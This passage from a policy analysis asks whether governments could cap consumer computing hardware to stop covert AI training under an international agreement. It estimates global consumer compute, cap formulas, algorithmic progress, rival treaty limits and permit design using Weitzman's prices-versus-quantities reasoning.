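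These numbers are still estimates. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. It puts OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 at 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, which it can check against figures the company has disclosed.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of consumer hardware. Kryś and colleagues say that governance research still needs a precise estimate of how much compute people could pool from consumer graphics cards. A year later, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a detailed study of how to enforce international AI agreements, left out consumer chips and called for further research on whether they could be used to break such an agreement. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia start from the company's data-centre sales, so they also leave out gaming cards that people have moved into Chinese data centres.

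Older estimates of the world's total computing power vary widely. *Global computing capacity*, by the research group AI Impacts, discusses one that runs from about 10^22 to 10^24 operations a second. DeLong guesses that 5 × 10^20 operations a second are in intensive use at any moment. That is about 250,000 H100e, far less than AI chips alone provide.

Shen and colleagues estimate that the phones sold from 2020 to 2024 can together perform 9,278 × 10^18 32-bit operations a second. This is probably too high, because their total for 2024 divided by their average per phone implies sales of two billion, while manufacturers ship about 1.2 billion a year. The choice of precision matters even more. The phones' total is equivalent to 156 million H100e when divided by the H100's 32-bit rate, but less than 5 million when divided by its 8-bit rate.

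The table roughly estimates the total compute of all consumer hardware. The numbers of devices are round figures based on about five years of sales, and the rates are guesses for an average device. For phones and ordinary PCs, the low rate counts little more than the graphics processor, while the high rate also includes circuits meant for inference.

| Device | Number | Operations a second, each (trillions) | Total (million H100e) |
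|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics chips in desktops and laptops | 300 million | 50 to 150 | 8 to 23 |
| Phones | 6 billion | 1 to 15 | 3 to 45 |
| Other PCs | 1 billion | 2 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Consoles | 130 million | 10 to 40 | 1 to 3 |
| All | | | about 12 to 76 |

On paper, the public owns about as much compute as all the world's AI data centres, within a factor of a few, but that hardware would provide much less for training. If the whole stock were discounted by the same proportion as the RTX 5090 in the example above, it would count as about 0.3 to 2 million H100e.

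Plan A estimates that a frontier run would need 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 100,000 H100s working at 30% of their peak, or between 5 and 30% of the discounted consumer stock. Plan A's figure is at the low end of that range. But Grok 4 dates from 2025, and frontier runs grow about fivefold a year. A run ten times larger would need at least half of the world's consumer hardware, so Plan A may understate how difficult a frontier run on these devices would be.

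Growth is the other thing a regulator needs to know, and here Plan A may err in the opposite direction. Alexander's mid-2030s date for a doubling of consumer compute implies growth of only about 8% a year. Shen and colleagues find that the power of phones and laptops has been rising about 20% a year and that of desktops 29%. Even if the number of devices stayed the same, the total would double in three or four years, so around 2030. Alexander's date would make more sense if it referred to something between compute and the number of devices. Phone sales, for example, were growing only about 1% a year when GSMA Intelligence wrote *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*

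Consumer compute is growing far more slowly than the stock of AI chips. If AI chips keep growing 2.6-fold a year and consumer hardware 1.3-fold, the ratio of AI chips to consumer hardware will double every year.

### Where to draw the line

Most devices contribute almost no computing power, so a regulator would gain little by counting them all. Folding@home is a useful guide, although it simulates proteins rather than training AI. At its peak it had about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics processors supplied about 94% of the computing power, so each one supplied, on average, as much as about 270 ordinary processors. Counting only the graphics processors would have missed about 6% of the total.

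American export rules already sort chips by a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. In simplified form,

TPP = P × b,

where P is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second and b is the number of bits in each number. Multiplying by the bits stops a manufacturer from gaining or losing merely by quoting a different precision. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits, and the same at 16 bits, where it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Dividing any chip's TPP by 15,832 gives its H100e.

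In October 2023 the US government brought gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more under its controls on exports to China. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285. Within about ten weeks, Nvidia announced a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under the limit. Nvidia did the same with the next generation.

| Card | Released | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
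|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D (China) | December 2023 | 4,708 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D (China) | January 2025 | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 (China) | August 2025 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

All the Chinese versions score within 2% of the limit. The first two kept the originals' full memory and bandwidth, which the limit did not cover. Nvidia cut both in the V2, a few months after the US government began also restricting some chips by memory bandwidth. Nvidia was selling what the rules allowed and did nothing underhand.

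For a cap on total compute, though, the result would be poor. A million RTX 4090s equal about 334,000 H100e, and a million RTX 4090 Ds about 297,000. A permit scheme with the same threshold would have reduced the compute in each card by 11% and then stopped counting the other 89%. It would be safer to charge for every card in proportion to its TPP, so that a manufacturer who cut TPP by 11% would reduce the charge by only 11%.

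Classifying chips by purpose has different weaknesses. The export rules' exception for powerful gaming cards covers only those not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". A manufacturer controls its own marketing, and a buyer can put a gaming card in a data centre anyway. IAPS nevertheless advised the government to keep this distinction for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not get round. It hoped a technical definition would eventually replace the distinction, and urged manufacturers to make gaming chips more distinct from data-centre chips.

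Some desktop hardware may be classed as AI chips instead of consumer hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted an international treaty that would control AI chips. One contributor to the draft says that Nvidia sells desktop graphics processors marketed for AI, often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips on most measures. The contributor expects the treaty to class these processors as AI chips, but only tentatively, because the draft mostly leaves such definitions to a technical body. The contributor also thought that banning the best consumer graphics cards would be tolerable, but that banning ordinary laptops would be extremely costly or impossible.

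If a country took that approach, the best gaming cards would move from the consumer scheme to the stricter one for data centres. The consumer scheme would then need only a minimum score, below which devices didn't count. If the minimum were a TPP of 2,000, the scheme wouldn't apply to owners of an iPhone 16, which scores about 280, or an RTX 4050 laptop, which scores about 780. The RTX 5080, Nvidia's second-best gaming card, scores about 3,600 and would count.

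Two of the most common cards among PC gamers, the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, score only about 800 and 1,000, so a minimum of 2,000 would leave out a large part of the gaming compute that people already own. Lowering the minimum to 500 would include those cards, but also some thin office laptops. Intel advertises up to 120 trillion operations a second for laptop chips launched in 2024, which would give them a score of 960 if all those operations counted. To avoid charging for office laptops, the regulator would have to leave circuits that are useful only for inference out of the score, which would give manufacturers a reason to describe as many circuits as possible as inference-only.

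## Setting the cap and deciding when it starts

A regulator that can count consumer compute still has to decide how much of it is too much. That depends on how much a covert project would need and how much it could gather before anybody noticed. Suppose that a dangerous training run needs R units of consumer compute, and that a covert project can secretly gather at most a share g of the world's stock, S. The project can then get at most g × S. To keep that below R, the regulator needs

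S < R / g.

Nobody knows R or g exactly, so a careful regulator would lower the limit by a safety margin, m:

cap = (1 − m) × R / g.

### Plan A's numbers

Today's stock is the easiest unit for measuring everything. Plan A estimates that one run would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, so R is 0.05 to 0.10. If the stock doubles, one run takes half that share.

Astral Codex Ten gives no figure for g, the share of the world's devices that a covert project could gather unnoticed, but the trigger level implies one. If twice today's stock is the most that governments can safely allow, and R is 5%, then g is about 2.5%. With a safety margin of 20%, g is 2%, since 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.

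The AI Futures Project has estimated the equivalent share for AI chips. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. If 1.4% were also the limit for consumer hardware, the formula would allow 3.6 times today's stock before any margin. At 0.1% it would allow 50 times, so a trigger at twice today's level is cautious by that standard.

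However, the two kinds of hardware are hard to compare. Anyone can buy a laptop with cash, and a government might not need to buy devices at all if it could make a phone company or games publisher send an update that ran training work on customers' machines. But 2.5% of the world's consumer devices is nearly 200 million machines, and any of their owners might notice a hot phone or a high electricity bill, whereas a stolen shipment of AI chips fits in one warehouse. The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains quite uncertain.

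R is uncertain too. A run the size of Grok 4's would take between 5 and 30% of today's consumer compute, after discounts for slow connections and limited hours. If R is 30% and g is still 2.5%, the cap would be twelve times today's stock, compared with two times if R is 5%. R also depends on how long the project is willing to let the run take. If 5% of the world's devices could finish a run in 100 days, 1.4% could finish it in a year, though the project would have to stay hidden for longer. Plan A's restrictions last for years, so a slow run is a realistic threat.

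### How better algorithms lower the limit

All these figures assume today's training methods. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less compute, which is usually called algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years

R(t) = R(0) / a^t.

With a threefold fall each year, 5% becomes 1.7% after one year, 0.6% after two and 0.2% after three.

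A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, but this may be too low. It comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as a halving every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a 2.7-fold fall each year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models.

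The highest serious estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several levels of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly the compute needed fell. It then averages these rates, using weights the author chose by judgement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar comparison to check its statistical estimates.

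Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such trend lines often rest on a handful of models, and that some imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Its best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is probably the best current estimate, because it includes the later stages of training, which most older studies leave out. A simpler check suggests a fall of only twofold to fivefold each year, because the small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard knowledge test.

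The range makes a large difference to a cap. The table starts from a run that needs 5% of the world's roughly 7.4 billion consumer devices, or about 370 million average ones, and shows what the same run would need three years later.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Share of today's devices after three years | Number of average devices |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.6% | 46 million |
| Threefold | 0.2% | 14 million |
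| Tenfold | 0.005% | 370,000 |
| Fiftyfold | 0.00004% | 3,000 |

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, a modern design, with an older one. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The advantage exceeded 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP. Two such scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Further improvements should therefore help a covert project less as the training run it needs gets smaller.

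*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that gains independent of scale were only 2.6-fold over those eleven years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, 5% would fall only to 3.9% after three years. But a pooled run that needs hundreds of millions of devices is very large, so at first it would benefit from nearly all the new methods. The paper's experiments also stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while its conclusions are about a scale 100,000 times larger.

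A covert project could also save compute by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the teacher's training compute. The teacher could be any legal model that the project can query or download. Distillation mainly helps a project catch up with existing models and is much less useful for overtaking them. MIRI's sixtyfold estimate is also for catching up.

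Progress can also come in jumps. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the arrival of the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If R is 5%, another such jump would cut it to 0.7% with little warning. To allow for that, the regulator would need a safety margin of 86%. With g at 2%, this margin would put the cap at about a third of the hardware people already own.

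### A fixed danger level or a moving one

If "dangerous" means a fixed level of ability, a fixed cap soon fails. Suppose the safe limit starts at twice today's stock and R falls threefold a year. The limit then drops below today's stock within eight months, and after three years it is 7% of today's stock. Consumer devices last about five years, so even a total ban on sales would remove only a fifth of today's stock each year. To keep up, governments would have to collect people's computers, which nobody in this debate proposes.

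The alternative is to call a covert model dangerous only if it comes close to the best legal models. If research is public, as Plan A requires, new algorithms help legal developers about as much as they help a covert project, so a drops out of the calculation and only the amount of hardware matters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Consumer compute grows perhaps 1.3-fold a year. The share of the world's consumer hardware needed to match the legal frontier would rise from 5% to 19% in one year and to 74% in two, and after three years all of it would not be enough. On this definition, governments would not need a consumer cap as long as legal training runs kept growing that fast.

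Plan A's preference for bigger training runs over cleverer methods relies on this kind of lead because algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, as a member of its team explains in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. A state whose secret model is several years behind the legal ones would find it hard to gain a military or economic advantage. Governments could also use their better models to fix software flaws before the weaker model found them.

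But a lead doesn't protect against everything. Scher and colleagues expect some AI-assisted technologies to favour the attacker, and give biological weapons as a possible example. If a model can help make a pathogen that nobody can stop, having a better model does little to protect the government. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines danger in absolute terms. A model counts as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help develop a system that would, or be modified to do either. A model that could automate AI research would meet that definition however far ahead the legal frontier was.

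A moving definition also works only while the frontier advances. In Plan A, governments hold AI at the level of top human experts from about 2035. A covert project would then be trying to reach a fixed level of capability, and each improvement in algorithms would reduce the compute needed to reach it.

Keeping a large lead over covert projects makes them less worrying, but it would also make a collapse of the deal worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that legal compute in the plan grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, all those chips would be available for a much faster race to superintelligence.

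Plan A's consumer trigger fits a fixed definition better than a moving one, because it compares future hardware with what a frontier model would need in 2026. By the 2030s, that model would be far behind the legal frontier. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's 2032 cap on US AI compute as 5 billion H100e. All the consumer hardware in the world today has a capacity on paper of at most about 76 million H100e, so twice as much would equal at most about 3% of that cap. A covert project using a small part of that 3% would matter only if a relatively weak model could still do great harm. In that case, the trigger would also have to account for algorithmic progress since 2026, which might have made even today's stock of hardware dangerous.

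Regulators could manage this better by naming a few abilities they consider dangerous at any time, such as automating AI research, and re-estimating each year how much compute those abilities take. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would provide some of the evidence, because medium-sized training runs would be monitored under it, partly so that officials could see how much ability a given amount of compute produces. If R fell quickly, though, a consumer cap might no longer work.

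### Annual sales or devices in use

The formula limits the stock of devices in use, but regulators can measure sales more easily. If people buy F units of compute a year and keep each device for L years, the stock eventually settles at

S = F × L.

For example, if people buy 1.2 billion phones a year and each phone lasts five years, the stock is 6 billion phones. To hold the stock at a chosen level, the regulator would cap annual sales at that level divided by the lifetime in years.

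Caps differ in how they treat replacements. Suppose a gamer scraps an RTX 3060, with a TPP of about 800, and buys an RTX 5090, with a TPP of about 6,700. Under a cap on the number of devices, the total would not change, even though the gamer's compute has risen more than eightfold. Under a cap on compute in use, the total would rise by about 5,900, because scrapping the old card would free up 800. Under a cap on annual sales of compute, the new card would use up 6,700 of the year's quota whatever happened to the old one.

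A cap on compute in use matches the danger more closely than a cap on sales, because it would still count an old graphics card that a gamer gave to a friend instead of scrapping. But it would be harder to enforce than a sales cap, which only requires counting devices at the factory. Someone would have to track billions of devices, including phones lying in drawers, and check that owners had destroyed the ones they claimed credit for.

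Its weakness is that L, the average life of a device, can change. If a cap made new laptops more expensive, people would keep their old ones longer. If the average life rose from five years to seven, the same annual sales would eventually lead to a 40% larger stock. The regulator should therefore assume a longer life than current habits suggest.

Arms control offers examples of both approaches. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers accepted limits on their warships, declared the tonnage of their largest ships and promised to notify one another when they replaced one. That was practical because battleships are few and hard to hide. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would instead allow limits on annual AI chip production, set high enough to replace ageing chips and permit modest growth. Consumer devices are far more numerous than battleships or AI chips, so a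 sales cap is the only realistic choice.

### When the cap should start

Plan A's trigger is based on production heading for twice its current level, and production gives earlier warning than the stock of compute people own. If people buy 20 units of compute a year and keep them for five years, the stock is steady at 100. If a boom then raises sales by 50% a year, to 30, 45, 67.5 and so on, sales double during the second year, but the stock doesn't double until early in the fourth.

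The table shows the effect of limiting sales to 40 units a year, the level that would eventually hold the stock at 200. It compares starting the limit in year 3, just after sales have doubled, with starting it in year 5.

| End of year | Stock if the cap starts in year 3 | Stock if the cap starts in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135 | 135 |
| 3 | 155 | 183 |
| 4 | 175 | 264 |
| 5 | 195 | 284 |
| 6 | 205 | 294 |
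| 7 | 200 | 289 |
| 8 | 200 | 261 |
| 9 | 200 | 200 |

If the cap starts promptly, the stock stays almost exactly within the limit. If it starts two years late, the stock keeps rising even after the cap begins, peaks at nearly three times its original size and doesn't come back down until year 9. A government could bring it down faster only by buying back devices that people had bought legally.

Acting before production doubles requires a forecast, and the body that inspects chip factories under the wider agreement would be best placed to make it. It would know how many consumer chips each factory makes, and because new factories take years to build, it could estimate maximum output in advance. Demand is harder to predict, especially when it is unclear whether an AI boom is starting.

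The forecaster would also come under political pressure. A forecast of fast growth would bring limits on sales, so device makers would argue for a forecast of slower growth, and governments might support them. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body can change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the US and China both approve it. If a consumer cap had the same procedure, either country could prevent a change to the cap from lasting more than thirty days.

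An automatic rule would avoid that problem. The cap could begin, for example, once twelve months of factory output exceeds 1.5 times the 2026 level. This would require no forecast or vote, but negotiators would have to choose the threshold years in advance and specify whether it applied to the number of devices or to their compute, which is growing much faster.

The cost of bad timing depends mostly on how likely a covert project is. On the invented figures used earlier, starting the cap too early would cost buyers of gaming PCs $250 million a year, while starting it too late would expose the world to an expected loss of $100 billion a year. One year's delay would cost as much as starting 400 years early. If the annual chance of disaster were one in 40,000 instead of 1%, starting a year early would cost the same as starting a year late. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

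Barnett argues for acting early because there is no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much, and governments may find out only after passing the limit. But the early steps Barnett recommends are inexpensive, such as tracking AI chips and improving the technology for monitoring them. For consumer hardware, the same reasoning supports counting chips at the factory now, when it costs little, but gives much weaker support to limiting sales before any boom has begun.

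### Limits in other proposals

Several other proposals put numbers on compute, though they limit different things.

| Proposal | What it limits | Level |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | One unregistered cluster of chips | 16 H100e |
| MIRI's draft treaty | One training run | 10^24 FLOP |
| Anthony Aguirre | One training run | 10^27 FLOP |
| Anthony Aguirre | The speed of a running AI system | 10^20 FLOP a second |
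| US AI Diffusion Rule | One country's imports of AI chips, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP |

MIRI chose its two numbers to work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak 8-bit rate, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small cluster could therefore train modest models freely, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. Training runs between those two sizes would need approval. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because governments can't recall the many powerful models people have already downloaded.

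The cluster limit also balances privacy against safety. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns that many. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. The treaty's drafters think inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably ones with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so reaching the limit would take roughly 50 to 160 PCs. It would take 38 RTX 5090s.

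A pool of home computers could still break this treaty. Its definition of a cluster covers chips in one place, chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, and chips networked to work on the same task. Home broadband is hundreds of times slower than that, but pooled training would count because the machines share a task. The treaty would thus ban large-scale pooled training without limiting how many computers people own.

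A consumer cap could not enforce MIRI's limit on training runs of 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size uses 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4, and 200 H100s could finish it in 100 days at 30% of their peak. About 17,000 borrowed RTX 5090s could do the same, even after allowing for slow connections and an eight-hour day. Those cards make up between 0.01% and 0.07% of the world's discounted consumer compute. If a covert project could gather 2.5% of the world's consumer compute, the formula would set the cap at no more than 3% of what people own today.

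The limit is about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it this low because they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, and because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They also want to restrict AI research. Without such restrictions, they say, if algorithms improved threefold each year, the cluster limit would have to fall threefold each year too. Starting from 16 H100e, the limit would reach the level of a single RTX 5090 in a little over three years, or in about 19 months if algorithms improved tenfold each year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

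The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow training runs a thousand times larger. The *Appendixes* to his Keep the Future Human give an example ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's run. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would have passed that ceiling around the end of 2025. A consumer cap would add little at that level, because a run just above the ceiling would need 10 to 60% of the world's discounted consumer compute.

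Aguirre also limits how fast an AI system may run, since a system with enough hardware can think faster or work as many copies at once. The ceiling of 10^20 FLOP a second is about the 8-bit peak rate of 50,000 H100s. Above 10^18, or roughly 500 H100s, a cluster would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. Aguirre counts the compute used to train a teacher model toward the student's total, so that developers can't use distillation to get around the training limit. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that their systems were safe.

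The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to becoming law. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to keep the largest AI projects in the US and allied countries. Eighteen close allies, including Taiwan, faced no national limit, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That many chips could do a training run half the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it.

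Of these limits, the Diffusion Rule's cap is the most like one on consumer hardware, because many buyers share one total. Such a total is awkward to divide. India's basic allocation was the same as Luxembourg's, although India has about two thousand times as many people. With data-centre chips, this mainly affected a few large companies. If governments divided a cap on phones and laptops the same way, Luxembourg would have far more than it could use, and most Indians could not buy a new phone.

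## Choosing a tax or a cap, and issuing the permits

A regulator that has decided how much consumer compute to allow can hold sales to that amount with a tax or with a fixed number of permits. The two have the same effect when the regulator knows exactly how buyers will respond.

### A market with 80 million permits

Suppose that shops sell 100 million identical devices a year at $1,000, and that manufacturers can make any number of them at that cost. Suppose also that the price elasticity of demand is minus one, which means that a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 1%. Buyers then spend $100 billion a year whatever the price, P, so the number of devices sold is

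Q = $100 billion / P.

The government now requires a permit for each device and issues only 80 million. The price rises until people want just 80 million devices, which happens at $100 billion / 80 million = $1,250. A device still costs $1,000 to make, so a permit is worth $250, and all the permits together are worth $20 billion.

As with tax revenue, that $20 billion only changes hands. The real loss is the use of 20 million devices. They were worth $22.3 billion to the people who would have bought them, and they would have cost $20 billion to make:

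$100 billion × ln(100/80) − $20 billion ≈ $2.3 billion.

The cap is therefore worth having only if each device it keeps from being sold would have done at least $116 of harm on average. A tax of $250 per device would raise the same $20 billion and destroy the same $2.3 billion of value.

### When a cap beats a tax

The two policies give different results when the regulator misjudges demand. If people want 20% more devices at every price than the regulator expected, the $250 tax lets sales reach 96 million. Under the cap, sales stay at 80 million and the permit price doubles to $500. If demand is 20% lower than expected, the tax cuts sales to 64 million, while the cap has no effect and permits are worth nothing.

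In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which kind of mistake costs more. Weitzman assumes that the regulator wants more of something good, such as clean air. Here the good thing is safety from pooled training, and people provide it by going without devices. If they go without q devices, they lose C(q) in value and the world avoids B(q) of harm. The advantage of a tax over a cap, in dollars, is roughly

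Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

C″ measures how quickly the cost of giving up one more device rises as people give up more of them. B″ measures how quickly the benefit of giving up one more device changes, and is negative when that benefit shrinks. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost, which here means its error about demand. The tax is better if Δ is positive.

A cap is better than a tax if, as sales grow, the harm from one more device rises faster than buyers' willingness to pay falls. Larger errors in estimating demand make the choice matter more, but they don't change which option is better. In the invented market, when sales are near 80 million devices, willingness to pay falls by about $16 for each extra million sold. So a cap is better if the harm from one more device rises by more than $16 for each extra million, and a tax is better if it rises by less.

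Suppose that every device does $250 of harm, however many there are. The tax is exactly right if it equals that harm, because people then buy a device only if they value it at more than its cost plus the harm. The cap prevents some of these worthwhile purchases when demand is high and allows some that aren't worthwhile when demand is low, which wastes about $2 billion a year on average.

Suppose instead that devices do no harm up to 80 million, and that each one beyond that does $2,000 of harm. The cap is right whether demand is high or low. When demand is high, the tax allows 16 million harmful devices, for a net loss of $26 billion. When demand is low, the tax needlessly deters 16 million buyers, who together lose a little under $2 billion.

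Pooled training looks more like this second case, since a covert project either can gather enough machines or can't. Weitzman gives a similar military example, the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence, and concludes that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such situations. Far below the danger level, one more device does almost no harm. A tax or cap would then cost $2.3 billion a year and achieve almost nothing, so neither is worth having at today's levels.

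But the argument for a cap assumes that the regulator knows where the danger starts. Suppose the regulator knows only that the danger level lies somewhere between 80 million and 480 million devices, with every point equally likely. The expected harm from one more device then rises slowly, by $2,000 / 400 = $5 for each extra million devices, and Weitzman's rule favours a tax. The real uncertainty is wider, because the safe limit could be a few per cent of today's consumer compute or more than ten times as much, depending on the assumptions.

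Devices also accumulate, so one year's mistake matters less than it would if they lasted only a year. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's rule to harms that depend on an accumulated stock. For greenhouse gases, they found that a price brings several times the net benefit of a quantity limit. Accumulation matters less for consumer devices, because a year's sales make up about a fifth of the stock, while a year's carbon emissions are a tiny part of the amount already in the air. Even so, selling 96 million devices instead of 80 million would add only 4% to a stock of 400 million, and the government could raise the tax the next year.

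However, an AI boom would probably increase both the demand for devices and the danger from them. Weitzman shows that the case for a cap is stronger when the two rise together, because a tax lets sales grow just when they do the most harm. A cap is also much easier for another country to check. A government could tax laptops in public and quietly refund the manufacturers, but foreign inspectors can count the laptops that leave a factory. For a deal like Plan A's, in which each side expects the other to cheat, ease of checking is probably a better reason for a cap than anything in Weitzman's formula.

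### A price floor and ceiling

Governments can combine a tax and a cap by issuing a fixed number of permits, refusing to sell any below a minimum price, and promising to sell extra ones at a maximum price. The table shows the invented market with a minimum of $100 and a maximum of $400.

| Demand | Tax of $250 | Cap of 80 million | Cap with floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 80 million sold | 80 million sold, permit $250 | 80 million sold, permit $250 |
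| 20% higher | 96 million sold | 80 million sold, permit $500 | 86 million sold, permit $400 |
| 20% lower | 64 million sold | 80 million sold, permit $0 | 73 million sold, permit $100 |

Without such limits, permit prices can swing so widely that a laptop maker could hardly plan around them. In Singapore, anyone registering a new car since 1990 has needed a certificate of entitlement, which the government auctions in limited numbers. The certificate for a small car cost S$2 at one auction in November 2008 and more than S$100,000 in late 2023.

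The price floor protects against issuing too many permits. Joel Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that the European Union gave out too many when it opened its carbon market in 2005, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. During a slump, a floor in a compute scheme would also keep manufacturers under pressure to redesign their chips.

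The ceiling is riskier, because it allows sales above the cap when demand is booming. If the cap sits just below a dangerous level of compute, six million extra devices could push the total past it. In California's carbon market, if the state sells permits above its cap at the ceiling price, it has to spend the money on equal cuts elsewhere. A compute regulator could similarly use the money to buy and destroy old devices. The 5.7 million extra permits in the example would raise about $2.3 billion, or $400 for each device the regulator needed to remove. The regulator would have to match compute rather than the number of devices, since scrapping an old phone doesn't make up for a new graphics card.

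### Who holds the permits

In Singapore the car's owner holds the certificate. It lasts ten years, after which the owner must pay again or give up the car, and the government sets each new quota largely by counting the vehicles taken off the road. The scheme therefore limits the number of cars in use, which is what causes congestion. It works because Singapore has only about a million motor vehicles, and each has a number plate.

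Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in fridges and air conditioners, and they warm the climate strongly when they leak. Under a 2020 US law, the Environmental Protection Agency gives yearly allowances to the companies that make or import HFCs, and it will cut the total by 85% by 2036. People who own fridges need no permit.

Permits for consumer compute would have to follow the HFC model. Billions of people own phones and computers, but at most a few hundred companies make or import nearly all of them. Those companies would hand in permits for each device when they first sold it.

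A company also uses up more HFC allowances for a kilogram of a strongly warming gas than for a kilogram of a weak one. A compute scheme could likewise require more permits for chips with a higher TPP, the score used in American export rules. If a permit for one point of TPP cost 25 cents, an iPhone 16 would need $70 of permits and a gaming laptop with an RTX 4050 chip would need $195. An RTX 5090 would need $1,676, which would nearly double its launch price.

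### Auctions, free permits and banking

Buyers would pay $1,250 for a device whether the government auctioned the permits or gave them away. A manufacturer that received a free permit could sell it to a rival for $250, and would give up that money if it used the permit to sell a device for less. Free permits would therefore give manufacturers $20 billion.

Governments often give permits away anyway. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) note in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the EU, China, California and South Korea do this in their carbon markets, mainly to keep companies from moving to places with laxer rules. That reason hardly applies to consumer devices. If the permit requirement depends on where a device is sold, a manufacturer can't avoid it by moving its factory abroad.

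The simplest way to give permits away is grandfathering, in which each company receives permits for a fixed fraction of its past sales. This rewards companies for having sold a lot of compute. If they know in advance which years will count, they have a reason to sell as much as they can in those years, which would enlarge the stock just before the cap began. The HFC programme avoided this by using sales from 2011 to 2019, before the law existed. It also reserved some allowances for new companies, which would otherwise have had to buy all of theirs from established rivals.

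Auctions avoid these problems and show everyone what a permit is worth. Singapore holds one twice a month, and all the winners in a category pay the same price. The main danger in a compute auction would be that a large company such as Apple or Samsung bought extra permits to keep them from competitors, so the rules should limit how many one company can hold.

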